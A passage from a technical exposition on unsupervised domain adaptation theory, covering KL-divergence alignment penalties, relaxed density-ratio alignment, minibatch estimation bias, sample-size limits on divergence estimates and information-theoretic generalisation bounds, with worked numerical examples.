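Dong and colleagues also show that adaptation can be easy even when the divergence is large. They put the source on a quarter of a circle and label each point by its side of a line through the centre. If the target is the opposite quarter, each target point has the opposite label to the source point across the circle, so the learner can label the target perfectly. If the target is an adjacent quarter, even the best strategy has an average risk of 0.125. KL(T‖S) is infinite in both cases. Their measure distinguishes the two cases, but it requires the probabilities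 of the possible labelling rules, which nobody knows for a collection of photographs.

In *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2025) call features transferable if they contain little information specific to one domain, and discriminative if they keep the information that the domains share, which in their setting includes everything relevant to the label. Their Theorem 4.1 states that minimising the source loss and the divergence between domains makes source features more transferable and more discriminative, but makes target features only more transferable. The source loss makes the encoder keep label information in the source, but no term in the objective does the same for the target. They therefore add one that makes target features more discriminative.

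The theorem doesn't quantify the resulting target error. It also rests on strong assumptions, including that the inputs in each domain contain all the information about the label. The definitions use the mutual information between source and target inputs, which makes sense for pairs such as an MRI scan and an X-ray of the same patient, but independently drawn collections of images have no such pairing.

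### When alignment is safe

Under covariate shift, alignment is safe if the classifier fits the source well and the conditions of Proposition 2 hold, mainly overlap and sufficiency. Without overlap, alignment is safe if generalised label shift holds, the class weights are right and the source error is low on every class. Alignment is also safe if λ* after encoding, the source error and the divergence between representations are all small.

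| Condition | What a learner can check without target labels |
|---|---|
| The encoder keeps label information on the source | Loss on held-out source data limits how much it has lost |
| Representations have similar distributions | Samples from both domains give an estimate |
| Inputs overlap | Samples can suggest that overlap fails, but rarely confirm it |
| Labels given inputs are unchanged | Nothing, without further assumptions |
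| Generalised label shift holds | The reweighted source must match the target, but a match doesn't prove it |
| λ* is small after encoding | High error on the source can rule it out, but nothing can confirm it |

The check on generalised label shift can be very weak. If the encoder outputs only whether a digit has a bar, the reweighted source matches the target exactly in both versions of the ones and sevens example, even though generalised label shift holds in only one.

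A few target labels would often show whether alignment has done harm. In the noise-free example of swapped classes, one labelled target input is enough to tell the harmful encoder from the good one. For the classifier that looks for a bar, 200 labelled target images would give an estimate of the error rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is usually enough to tell 12% from 23%.

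## Training with a KL penalty and the choice of direction

Nguyen and colleagues train the encoder and the classifier together by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_S(z,y)}[-\ln\hat p(y|z)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T(z)\|p_S(z))+\beta_{\mathrm{aux}}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S(z)\|p_T(z)).$$

The first two terms are the source log loss and the marginal term, which is weighted by β. The third is an auxiliary term, weighted by β_aux, which was added because it was found to align the domains faster. In the digit experiments, β is 0.3 and β_aux is 0.1.

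This objective differs from the bound, which contains the square root of the divergence. With M = 3 and no conditional term, the bound rises by 1.5 per nat when the marginal term is 0.5 nats, and by 0.3 per nat when it is 12.5 nats. The weight β therefore has to be tuned, because the theory does not supply its value.

### One training step

1. Draw B labelled images $(x_i^S,y_i)$ from the source and B unlabelled images $x_i^T$ from the target. For the digits, B is 256.
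2. Run the encoder on all 2B images. For each image it outputs a mean and a variance for every feature, $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma^2(x)$.
3. Draw one representation per image, with ε a fresh standard normal number for every feature:
$$z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,\varepsilon.$$
4. Approximate each domain's density by averaging the normal densities of its B images:
$$q_S(z)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\mathcal N\big(z;\mu(x_i^S),\sigma^2(x_i^S)\big),\qquad q_T(z)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\mathcal N\big(z;\mu(x_i^T),\sigma^2(x_i^T)\big).$$
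5. Estimate both divergences by averaging log ratios over the drawn representations:
$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(T\|S)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\ln\frac{q_T(z_i^T)}{q_S(z_i^T)},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(S\|T)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\ln\frac{q_S(z_i^S)}{q_T(z_i^S)}.$$
6. Compute the average of $-\ln\hat p(y_i|z_i^S)$ over the source images and add the two estimates, multiplied by β and β_aux.
7. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights of the encoder and the classifier, update them with an optimiser such as Adam, and start again with new images.

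The formula in step 3 is called the reparameterisation trick. All the randomness is in ε, which doesn't depend on the network's weights. This makes z a differentiable function of μ and σ, so the gradient can pass through it to the encoder.

Step 4 works because $p_S(z)$ is the average of $p(z|x)$ over all source inputs, and a minibatch average approximates it. This approximation biases the estimated divergence for any finite B. It is best to work with logarithms throughout, because a product of hundreds of normal densities can be too small for a computer to represent.

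Classifying an image after training takes several draws of z, but they add little computation because the encoder runs only once and the classifier is often a single layer.

### What it saves

The method changes only the last layer of an ordinary encoder, which doubles in size to output variances as well as means. Computing the penalty requires the density of each of the 512 sampled representations under each of 512 normal distributions. With 256 features, that comes to about 67 million terms, while the encoder for the digits performs roughly 80 billion multiplications on the same images.

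Adversarial alignment needs a second network, a discriminator, to tell the domains apart. In domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), the usual version, the encoder learns to make the discriminator fail. The discriminator's loss is a good measure of the difference between the domains only while the discriminator is close to the best possible one, so its training has to keep up with the encoder's. To tune DANN, Nguyen and colleagues searched over the number of discriminator steps per encoder step (one to eight), the discriminator's weight decay, a gradient penalty, and the adversarial weight (0.01 to 100). The KL method has none of these settings except a weight for each divergence, and every part of the model minimises the same objective.

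The KL penalty requires a probabilistic encoder, because an encoder that maps each image to a single point gives no density to use in the log ratio.

### Representations outside the source

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that KL(T‖S) is a better penalty than other measures of difference, partly because it is zero-forcing, meaning that minimising it pushes the target's density towards zero wherever the source's density is zero. The classifier was not trained in those regions, so its answers there are unreliable.

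Suppose the source representations follow a standard normal distribution, and so do 95% of the target's, but the other 5% are centred six standard deviations from the source mean. KL(T‖S) is then 0.70 nats and KL(S‖T) is only 0.05. If the stray 5% are twelve standard deviations away, KL(T‖S) rises to 3.4 nats and KL(S‖T) stays at 0.05. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations with 5% of stray probability, where one direction grew with the square of the distance and the other stayed flat. Penalising KL(T‖S) therefore pushes the encoder to bring stray target representations back much more strongly than penalising KL(S‖T) does.

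### A target that matches half of the source

The argument also relies on KL(T‖S) being mode-seeking, meaning that it can stay small even when the target matches only some of the source's modes, or clusters. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a classifier for types of building. The source photographs come from urban and remote areas of one country, and the target photographs from urban areas of another. Ideally, the target representations would match only the urban cluster.

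For example, suppose the two source clusters are equally common normal distributions with unit variance and centres six standard deviations apart, and the target coincides with the urban cluster. Half of the source's probability is in the remote cluster, so the source density is half the target density at every target representation, and KL(T‖S) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For KL(S‖T), the log ratio of source to target density is −0.69 at urban source images but averages 17.3 at remote ones, where the target density is tiny. KL(S‖T) is the mean of these two values, 8.3 nats.

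The next table compares this with other places the target could be. The wide normal distribution has the same mean and variance as the whole source. The last column uses the weights from the digit experiments.

| Target representations | KL(T‖S) | KL(S‖T) | 0.3 KL(T‖S) + 0.1 KL(S‖T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the urban cluster | 0.69 | 8.31 | 1.04 |
| Halfway between the clusters, unit variance | 2.69 | 3.81 | 1.19 |
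| One wide normal distribution over both | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Same two clusters as the source | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the first three rows, KL(T‖S) is lowest on the urban cluster and KL(S‖T) is lowest for the wide distribution, even though 36% of the wide distribution lies more than two standard deviations from both cluster centres, where source images are rare. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the same contrast for a single normal distribution fitted to a fixed distribution with two modes.

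Either direction of the KL divergence gives a valid bound when the loss is bounded, so Wang and Mao say the choice can be ignored. But an encoder trained to minimise one direction may learn a quite different representation from an encoder trained to minimise the other.

Despite its small weight, the auxiliary term contributes 0.83 of the 1.04 in the urban row of the table, although Nguyen and colleagues say that KL(T‖S) still dominates the alignment. The term also reverses the ranking, giving the wide distribution the lower penalty. The urban cluster would have the lower penalty only if β_aux were below about 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a very small value or zero, and they tried values from 0 to 0.1 on photographs. On rotated digits, where the target contains every class in the source, they got better results with the term than without it.

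### Partial matching still has a cost

Even with β_aux at zero, the penalty for matching one of two equal clusters is 0.69 nats, which by Pinsker's inequality means that target risk can exceed source risk by at most 0.59M. The two risks are equal if urban buildings in the two countries have the same labels given their representations and the classifier is as accurate on urban photographs as on remote ones.

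KL(T‖S) is higher when the matching cluster is a smaller part of the source. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on training fast video generators, proves that the divergence of one component from a mixture of non-overlapping components is −ln π, where π is that component's share. If urban photographs make up 10% of the source, KL(T‖S) is 2.3 nats and the bound gives no information about the error. Yet a source of 100,000 photographs would include 10,000 urban ones, which may be plenty to learn from.

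The penalty also does not reliably distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones. A target that omits half of the source contains nothing new to the classifier, but its penalty (0.69 nats) is almost the same as that of a target with 5% of its representations six standard deviations outside the source (0.70 nats), where the classifier has seen no data.

### Both distributions move

The standard account of mode-seeking assumes that one of the distributions is fixed. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005), which Nguyen and colleagues cite for the idea, studies how to approximate a complex Bayesian network, a model of many linked random variables, with a simpler one. The complex network stays fixed while the approximation changes. In *CoDMD*, likewise, a student model learns to imitate a fixed teacher.

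With the source fixed, training on KL(T‖S) can settle on one cluster because an outcome that the target almost never produces has almost no gradient, however common it is in the source. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* gives the derivatives for a softmax distribution over a finite set of outcomes. If we apply these to a trainable target, the derivative of KL(T‖S) with respect to an outcome's score is proportional to the target's probability of that outcome. The derivative of KL(S‖T) is the target probability minus the source probability, so an outcome with probability 0.5 in the source and zero in the target has a gradient of −0.5, and training raises its score.

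The same paper adds that the two directions favour different solutions when the model family is not expressive enough to match the fixed distribution. If the model can match it exactly, both divergences reach their minimum of zero at that match. A deep encoder may well be flexible enough to spread the second country's urban photographs over both source clusters. This would reduce either penalty to zero, but might give many of the photographs the representation of a different kind of building. KL(T‖S) penalises the partial match less than some alternatives, but full alignment still has the lowest penalty.

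In domain adaptation, training can move the source representations as well as the target ones, because the same encoder produces both. Nguyen and colleagues warn that methods which match whole distributions might force the two source clusters to collapse into one, but their own penalty can also have this effect. When the target lies on the urban cluster, KL(T‖S) is 0.69 nats with the remote cluster six standard deviations away, 0.63 at four, 0.34 at two, and zero when the clusters merge. The source loss counteracts this only if merging makes the source labels harder to predict, which it may not do if urban and remote hotels are both labelled "hotel".

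The pull is weak while the clusters are far apart, and in this respect KL(T‖S) allows more flexibility than KL(S‖T). KL(S‖T) falls from 8.3 nats to 3.4 as the distance between the clusters shrinks from six standard deviations to four. So a larger β_aux makes collapse more likely.

### Putting a limit on the density ratio

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, propose a penalty that is zero as long as no representation is more than c times as common in the target as in the source:

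$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)}\le c\quad\text{for every } z.$$

They write the limit c as 1 + β, but here β is the weight of the penalty. Setting c = 1 requires exact alignment. With c = 2, the target in the buildings example exactly meets the limit, so the penalty is zero and nothing pushes the encoder to spread out the target or merge the source clusters. The limit applies in one direction only, so the source may contain any amount of material that the target lacks.

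The limit is enough to control the part of the risk that comes from changed frequencies. Let $r_S(z)$ be the average loss at z under source labels. Then

$$R_T(h)=\int p_T(z)\,r_S(z)\,dz+\eta\;\le\;c\,R_S(h)+\eta,$$

where η is the error from labels that differ between the domains at the same representation, as Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath defined it. If η is zero and the source error is 5%, the target error in the buildings example is at most 10%. The best limit that uses only the source error and the KL divergence of 0.69 nats is 45%.

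Wu and colleagues designed the method for changes in label frequency, where exact alignment forces errors. They prove that a perfect classifier can exist if c is at least the largest ratio of target to source frequency across the classes. If sevens rise from 50% of the source digits to 90% of the target digits, c must be at least 1.8.

Their general recipe can relax any f-divergence, a family that includes KL. Applied to KL(T‖S), with r for the density ratio at z, it gives

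$$D_c=\int_{r>c}p_T(z)\Big[\ln\frac{r}{c}-1+\frac{c}{r}\Big]dz.$$

The bracket is zero at r = c and grows as r rises above c, and representations with r below c contribute nothing. With c = 2, the target with 5% stray representations still has a penalty of 0.67 nats, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary KL. This penalty is closer than KL(T‖S) to the behaviour that Nguyen and colleagues want, because it penalises target representations outside the source but not source clusters that the target leaves empty. The densities from step 4 would give an estimate of r, so this penalty could replace the KL term without a discriminator. Neither group tested that combination.

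Wu and colleagues instead used adversarial training with relaxed versions of the Jensen–Shannon divergence and of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. One version needs only a small change to DANN. At each step, the program uses the discriminator to rank the source minibatch by how closely each representation resembles the target, and keeps the top 1/c. With c = 2, the target has to match only the most similar half of the source. Wu and colleagues admit that the procedure is not rigorously justified for minibatches, but they found that it worked well.

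Dhouib and Maghsudi (2022), in *Connecting Sufficient Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, place this idea in a more general theory. They define a discrepancy between measures whose total masses may differ, which is zero whenever the first has no more density than the second at any point. Comparing the target with c times the source in this way, and allowing every test function between 0 and 1, gives the total amount by which $p_T$ exceeds $c\,p_S$. For a loss between 0 and M this leads to

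$$R_T(h)\le c\,R_S(h)+M\int\max\{p_T(z)-c\,p_S(z),\,0\}\,dz+\eta.$$

Target representations outside the source add at most M times their share, however far away they are, as in Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath's bound, which penalises a lack of overlap. Dhouib and Maghsudi also use the source labels when relaxing the divergence, which connects the method to class reweighting.

### Choosing the limit

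On synthetic data with one normal distribution per class, Wu and colleagues changed the class frequencies from 50:50 in the source to 10:90 in the target. Training on the source alone gave 89% accuracy on the target, and DANN gave 59%. The relaxed Jensen–Shannon version of DANN reached 99.9% with c = 3. With c = 1.5, below the required 1.8, it averaged 66% and varied widely between runs.

They also adapted between MNIST and USPS, a set of digits scanned from American mail. In some tests they kept only half of the digit classes in the target, which doubles the frequency of each remaining class and so requires c to be at least 2. These are the target accuracies in per cent:

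| Task | Target digits | Source only | DANN | Relaxed, c = 2 | Relaxed, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 64.4 |
| MNIST to USPS | all | 66.7 | 78.5 | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 40.1 | 34.7 |
| USPS to MNIST | all | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.4 | 58.5 |

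When classes were missing, DANN did worse than no adaptation in three of the four tests, and relaxing it with c = 2 helped in all four. When all classes were present, the same relaxation reduced accuracy, in one case by 23 points with c = 5. The sorting version lost much less in that case, at most about 6 points. Choosing c therefore requires some idea of how far the label frequencies have shifted, because too small a c forces errors and too large a c does little to make the encoder align the domains.

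Relaxing the penalty does not keep η small, because swapping two classes satisfies the limit for every c, just as it satisfies exact alignment. Wu and colleagues therefore add an assumption about the inputs. Suppose the source contains small and medium cats and dogs, and the target medium and large ones. A series of dogs, each slightly larger than the last, leads from the medium dogs found in both domains to the largest dogs in the target. Suppose also that the encoder is continuous and keeps source cats and dogs apart by a gap, and that the limit on the density ratio leaves no target representations inside the gap. Then no dog in the series can end up on the cats' side. As a result, a classifier with no source errors has no target errors.

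Their Theorem 4.3 allows for exceptions:

$$R_T(h)\le c\,R_S(h)+3\delta_1+2c\,\delta_2+\delta_3.$$

δ₁ is the share of target representations where the density ratio may exceed c, δ₂ is the share of source inputs outside the two separated groups, and δ₃ is the share of target inputs that no such series connects to the source. With c = 2, a source error of 1%, δ₁ and δ₂ of 1% each, and δ₃ of 2%, the target error is at most 11%. A learner can check everything except δ₃ without target labels. For digits rotated by 75 degrees, δ₃ may be close to 1, because neither domain contains the intermediate angles that would link a tilted digit to an upright one.

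## What finite samples and the training algorithm add

The bound is stated for the exact distributions of the two domains, but training uses only a few hundred images at a time. The resulting estimate of the marginal term is too high on average, and an encoder can lower the estimate without bringing the domains any closer. The source risk in the bound is also an average over the whole source domain, whereas training minimises the loss on particular examples, which the weights may partly memorise.

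### Bias in the minibatch estimate

Nguyen and colleagues score each target representation under two mixtures of normal distributions, one built from the target images in the minibatch and one from the source images. The target mixture always includes the normal distribution that produced the representation. The source mixture has no such component, so the comparison favours the target mixture even when the domains are the same.

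Suppose an encoder has one feature, whose mean is 0, 1, 2 or 3 equally often in both domains. The true divergence is then zero. A minibatch of two images from each domain happens to have source means of 0 and 2 and target means of 1 and 3, and each sampled value equals its mean.

| Standard deviation | Target representation | Density, target mixture | Density, source mixture | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
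| 0.5 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.108 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.160 | 0.176 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.29 |

The estimate is the average log ratio, which falls from 1.65 to 0.10 nats when the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.5 to 2. The extra noise removes most of the penalty even though there was no shift to correct.

Such errors don't cancel over many minibatches. For a given set of images, the estimate averages KL(q_T‖q_S) over the encoder's random draws, where q_T and q_S are the two mixtures. KL divergence is convex in the pair of distributions, so by Jensen's inequality

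$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_T\|q_S)\big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(p_T(z)\|p_S(z)).$$

The bias can be very large when there are many features. Suppose the domains are identical and the encoder has 256 independent features, whose means vary between images with a standard deviation of 1. If the encoder's noise also has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate from 256 images per domain averages well over 100 nats. Raising the noise's standard deviation to 10 reduces the average to at most 2.6 nats. Real features are usually correlated, which makes the bias smaller.

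An encoder can lower the penalty by adding noise that blurs the differences between individual images, though the source loss limits how much noise it can add. This blurring may reduce overfitting, so a gain in target accuracy may not come entirely from alignment. One way to separate the two effects would be to apply the penalty between two batches of upright digits and then test the model on tilted ones.

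Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the bias and note that it disappears as the minibatch grows. They recommend large minibatches, although they found that moderate ones reduced accuracy only slightly. Another remedy is to score each target representation under the other B − 1 target images and under B − 1 source images. If the domains were identical, the two log densities would then have the same average, so the estimate would average zero however much noise the encoder added, though individual estimates could be negative.

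An estimate that is too high on average gives a cautious check of a trained model. If it averages 0.05 nats over a very large number of minibatches of new images, the marginal term is at most about 0.05 nats. The images must be new because training has already made the estimate small on the training images.

Turning that average into a guarantee takes a lot of data. If an encoder keeps the mean of each of its 256 features between 0 and 1 and fixes the standard deviation at 1, the divergence between two minibatch mixtures can be as high as 128 nats. Even if the program computes each divergence exactly, Hoeffding's inequality gives an average over 100 minibatches a margin of error of 16 nats at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.1 nats would take about 2.5 million minibatches.

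### How large a divergence a sample can establish

A more general limit applies to any method for showing that a divergence is large. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods that compute a lower bound on KL(T‖S) from N source samples, where the bound must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ for any two distributions. Theorem 3.1 shows that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, such a bound is at most ln N nats, even if the target distribution is known exactly.

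The proof compares the source with a slightly altered one:

$$\tilde S=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)S+\frac1N\,T.$$

The density of the altered source is at least 1/N times the target density everywhere, so KL(T‖S̃) is at most ln N. But a sample of N examples from S̃ has at least a 25% chance of containing none from the added target part, in which case it has the same distribution as a sample from S. If the method returned a value above ln N on samples from S with probability f, it would wrongly do so on samples from S̃ with probability at least f/4. The method is allowed to be wrong with probability at most δ, so f is at most 4δ.

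The limit is 5.5 nats with 256 source images and 9.1 nats with the roughly 9,300 upright digits that Nguyen and colleagues used for training. Establishing a divergence of 50 nats would take at least 5 × 10²¹ images. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives the same limit for a method that has only samples from both distributions.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula subtracts $\ln\mathbb{E}_S[e^g]$ from the target average of g. Very rare source examples with a large g can dominate that expectation, which makes the divergence hard to estimate from a sample. Suppose g is 20 on every target example and 0 on every source example in the sample. The estimated divergence is then 20 nats. But if g is also 20 on one in 10,000 examples in the source distribution, the true value of the formula is 9.2 nats, and a sample of 10,000 would miss all such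 examples 37% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues know the encoder's density p(z|x) exactly, but this doesn't remove the limit, because p_S(z) also depends on how often each input occurs in the source. Replacing an average of one in every N source images with a target image turns the distribution of source representations into the mixture that the proof needs. The encoder does bound the true divergence, however. If all the encoder's means lie within a distance D of one another and every feature has standard deviation σ, the marginal term can't exceed D²/(2σ²).

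Stronger assumptions allow larger guarantees. If both distributions are known to be normal with unit variance, we only need to estimate their means. With means 10 apart, 100 samples from each would establish a divergence of more than 45 nats, although ln 100 is only 4.6. McAllester and Stratos note that their theorem does not rule out such methods. They propose estimating mutual information as the difference between two separately estimated entropies. This worked better in their synthetic tests than existing lower bounds, but it guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound.

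The limit also doesn't apply to estimates that come without a guarantee. In the example with two images per domain, the minibatch estimate was 1.65 nats, which is above ln 2 (0.69 nats), even though the true divergence was zero.

Ozair and colleagues study methods that learn by making a KL divergence large, so a limit that grows only with the logarithm of the sample size seriously restricts those methods. Training for domain adaptation makes the divergence small instead. The error bound from Pinsker's inequality is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats, and the limit, ln N, is already above 2 nats with eight samples.

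A guarantee of low target error requires an upper limit on the divergence, which the theorem doesn't address. Rare examples also make that limit hard to establish from a sample. Suppose one target image in 10,000 has a representation 100 standard deviations from the source, and all other representations match the source exactly. The rare images contribute about 0.5 nats to the divergence, and Pinsker's inequality then allows the error rate to rise by up to 50 percentage points. A sample of 10,000 target images has a 37% chance of containing none of these images.

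### A sample-size bound and its conditions

Wang and Mao give an upper limit of this kind in their Theorem B.1. They choose a class of functions G and find the largest value that the Donsker–Varadhan expression reaches on the two samples when g comes from that class. Call this value KL_G. With n source and m target examples, the result has the form

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)\le \mathrm{KL}_G+C_1\sqrt{\frac{d_1\ln\frac{2em}{d_1}+\ln\frac4\delta}{m}}+C_2\sqrt{\frac{d_2\ln\frac{2en}{d_2}+\ln\frac4\delta}{n}}.$$

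The published statement swaps n and m, but in the proof the C₁ term comes from the target sample and the C₂ term from the source sample.

The pseudo-dimensions d₁ and d₂ measure how flexible the classes of functions g and $e^g$ are. A class has pseudo-dimension d if d is the largest number of points at which its functions can produce every pattern of values above and below some set of thresholds. The theorem requires that both pseudo-dimensions are finite, that G is rich enough to attain the true divergence, that g has a finite moment of some order above 2, and that the average of $e^g$ stays above a positive number α on both the source and the sample from it. C₁ depends on that moment, and C₂ is 2/α times the largest average of $e^g$ on the source for any g in G.

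The value of C₂ relies on a lemma that, as printed, requires only the average of each function to be bounded. This condition is too weak, because a function that is zero except on one example in a billion, where it is enormous, can have a moderate average even when every value in a sample of ordinary size is zero. The standard result requires the function's values to be bounded, so C₂ should contain the largest value of $e^g$ instead of its average. McAllester and Stratos found a related mistake in a theorem about MINE, a neural-network estimator of mutual information. The theorem's proof applied Hoeffding's inequality without allowing for the range of the exponential.

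The correction makes a large difference. If g lies between 0 and F, then α can be 1 and C₂ becomes $2e^F$. Reaching a divergence of K nats requires F to be at least K, so the number of source examples needed grows roughly as $e^{2K}$. With F = 3, a pseudo-dimension of 100 and 95% confidence, the source term alone is about 10 nats with 10,000 source examples. Reducing it to 0.1 nats would take about 270 million source examples.

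Theorem B.1 also concerns the joint divergence, so a learner without target labels can apply the argument only to the marginal term.

If there are only k possible combinations of input and label, Wang and Mao quote a classical result for how far a sample's frequencies can be from its own domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the KL divergence of the sample from the source is at most

$$\frac{k\ln(n+1)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

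This is 0.03 nats for the four combinations in the ones and sevens example, with 1,000 source examples and 95% confidence. It doesn't directly limit the error in an estimate of the divergence between domains. For instance, that estimate is infinite if the target sample contains a combination that is missing from the source sample by chance.

### From training loss to target risk

Wang and Mao also bound the gap between the target risk and the average loss on the source examples used for training. Write $s_i$ for the i-th of these n examples, including its label, W for the trained weights, and $\hat R_S(W)$ for the average loss on all n. If the loss is R-subgaussian when the trained weights meet an independent target example, their Theorem 5.1 gives

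$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[R_T(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\Big|\le\frac1{nm}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^m\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2R^2\,I_j(W;s_i)}+\sqrt{2R^2\,\mathrm{KL}(S\|T)}.$$

Here $I_j(W;s_i)$ is the mutual information between the weights and source example i when target image j is held fixed. It measures how much information the trained weights contain about that example. The expectations are over training samples and any randomness in training, so the theorem applies to an algorithm's average result, not to any particular trained model.

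The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula again, this time to compare two ways of pairing trained weights with an example. If the example is one that helped to train the weights, the average loss is the training loss. If it is an independent example from the target, the average loss is the target risk. For a fixed target image, the KL divergence between these two joint distributions is exactly

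$$I_j(W;s_i)+\mathrm{KL}(S\|T).$$

Applying the subgaussian condition puts this sum under a square root, and splitting the root into two gives the theorem. The single root is a tighter bound. If each term is 0.02 nats, the published bound limits the gap in error rate to 0.20, while the single root limits it to 0.14.

The divergence here is KL(S‖T), because training examples come from the source, but for bounded losses either direction will again do.

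The information term falls as the number of source examples grows, provided the algorithm doesn't store too much about each one. Suppose training selects one of 1,000 fixed classifiers. The choice contains at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of information about the whole training set. With 10,000 source examples, that averages less than 0.0007 nats per example, so the information term adds at most 1.9 percentage points to the gap in error rate. An algorithm that stores the full label of every example in a ten-class problem has an information term of more than 1, so the bound places no limit on its error rate.

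Wang and Mao present the theorem as an account of what unlabelled target images contribute, since each information term depends on one of them. They write the average information, given a target image, as

$$I(W;s_i|x_j^T)=I(W;s_i)+I(x_j^T;s_i|W).$$

They expect both parts to vanish as the samples grow. If training used only one image from each domain, someone who knew the weights and one image could work out the other. With thousands of images, the weights depend very little on any single pair.

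This argument doesn't show that target images reduce the information term. The last part of the equation is never negative, so fixing a target image cannot reduce the average information about a source example. Wang and Mao also give a version of the bound with $I(W;s_i)$ in place of $I_j(W;s_i)$, and say neither is always tighter.

For the KL method, Nguyen and colleagues replace KL(S‖T) on the inputs with the divergence between representations. The same argument justifies this replacement if the encoder is fixed before the training examples are drawn. But they train the encoder on those examples, so it might align the training images better than new ones. One can check for this with held-out images from both domains, without target labels.

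### The gradient penalty

To estimate how much the weights reveal, Wang and Mao analyse an algorithm that adds random noise to every update:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta_t\,G_t+N_t.$$

Here $G_t$ is the gradient on the current minibatches, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $N_t$ is normal noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$ in each coordinate. The weights can contain information about the source examples only through the gradients, which the noise partly hides.

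Suppose the source sample gives the gradient $G_t$, while the average gradient over possible source samples is $\bar G_t$. After the noise is added, the two possible updates have normal distributions with the same variance and means $\eta_t\|G_t-\bar G_t\|$ apart. The KL divergence between them is $\eta_t^2\|G_t-\bar G_t\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$, and its average limits what this step can reveal. Adding up all T steps limits the total information about the source sample, and dividing by n limits the average per example. Write $v_t$ for the average of $\|G_t-\bar G_t\|^2$, which is the variance of the gradient at step t, added over all the weights. The result is Theorem 5.3:

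$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[R_T(W)-\hat R_S(W)\big]\Big|\le R\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\frac{\eta_t}{\sigma_t}\Big)^2 v_t}+R\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(S\|T)}.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 source examples, the standard deviation of the noise equals the learning rate, and $v_t$ is 0.1 at every step. After 1,000 steps, the gradient term allows a gap of 5 percentage points in the error rate. After 100,000 steps, it allows 50 points. Smaller noise also makes the term larger, and with no noise it is infinite. Ordinary training adds no noise, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. Wang and Mao say they use noise only to simplify the analysis, and that related methods can handle ordinary gradient descent with extra terms.

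The variance of a gradient is never more than its average squared length. Wang and Mao therefore add that length to the training objective:

$$L(W)+\lambda_1\|\nabla L(W)\|^2.$$

For the KL method, L includes the source loss and both KL terms, and the gradient is taken with respect to the parameters of both the encoder and the classifier. The penalty requires no target labels. It can also be added to source-only training, and Wang and Mao report higher average accuracy in both cases. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, so each training step takes more computation.

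The connection between the theorem and the penalty is loose. The bound depends only on how much gradients differ between samples, but the penalty also discourages a large gradient that is the same for every sample. And once the penalty is part of the objective, training follows the gradient of the whole objective, not the gradient whose length is penalised.

### Limiting what the weights store about labels

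The other regulariser is aimed at memorised labels, which can lower the training loss even when the encoder isn't sufficient. When Wang and Mao apply Theorem 5.1 to representations, the information about a source example splits into two parts:

$$I(W;z_i,y_i)=I(W;z_i)+I(W;y_i|z_i).$$

The last term is what the weights store about the label beyond what the representation already shows. To limit it, choose any distribution Q over weights that may depend on $z_i$ but not on $y_i$. Then

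$$I(W;y_i|z_i)\le\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(W|z_i,y_i)\,\|\,Q(W|z_i))\big].$$

If the trained weights can be predicted well without the labels, they can't contain much information about the labels. Wang and Mao model P and Q as normal distributions centred on weights W and W̃. If both have variance σ², the KL divergence between them is ‖W − W̃‖²/(2σ²). Wang and Mao therefore add λ₂‖W − W̃‖² to the training objective, where W̃ belongs to an auxiliary classifier trained without the true source labels.

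Both classifiers start with the same weights. At each step:

1. The program computes the source loss, the alignment penalty and the squared distance between the two classifiers' weights.
2. It uses the total to update the main classifier and the encoder.
3. The main classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the target images in the minibatch.
4. The auxiliary classifier takes one training step on these pseudo-labels, while the encoder and the main classifier stay fixed.

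The auxiliary classifier can also learn from pseudo-labels for the source images, but Wang and Mao found that leaving these out made no difference.

Suppose the main classifier has memorised a wrong label for one unusual source image. Few target images are likely to have a similar representation, so the pseudo-labels will seldom reflect the mistake and the auxiliary classifier probably won't learn it. The distance penalty then pulls the main classifier away from the mistake. A rule that applies to many images will usually appear in the pseudo-labels too, so the penalty interferes with it less.

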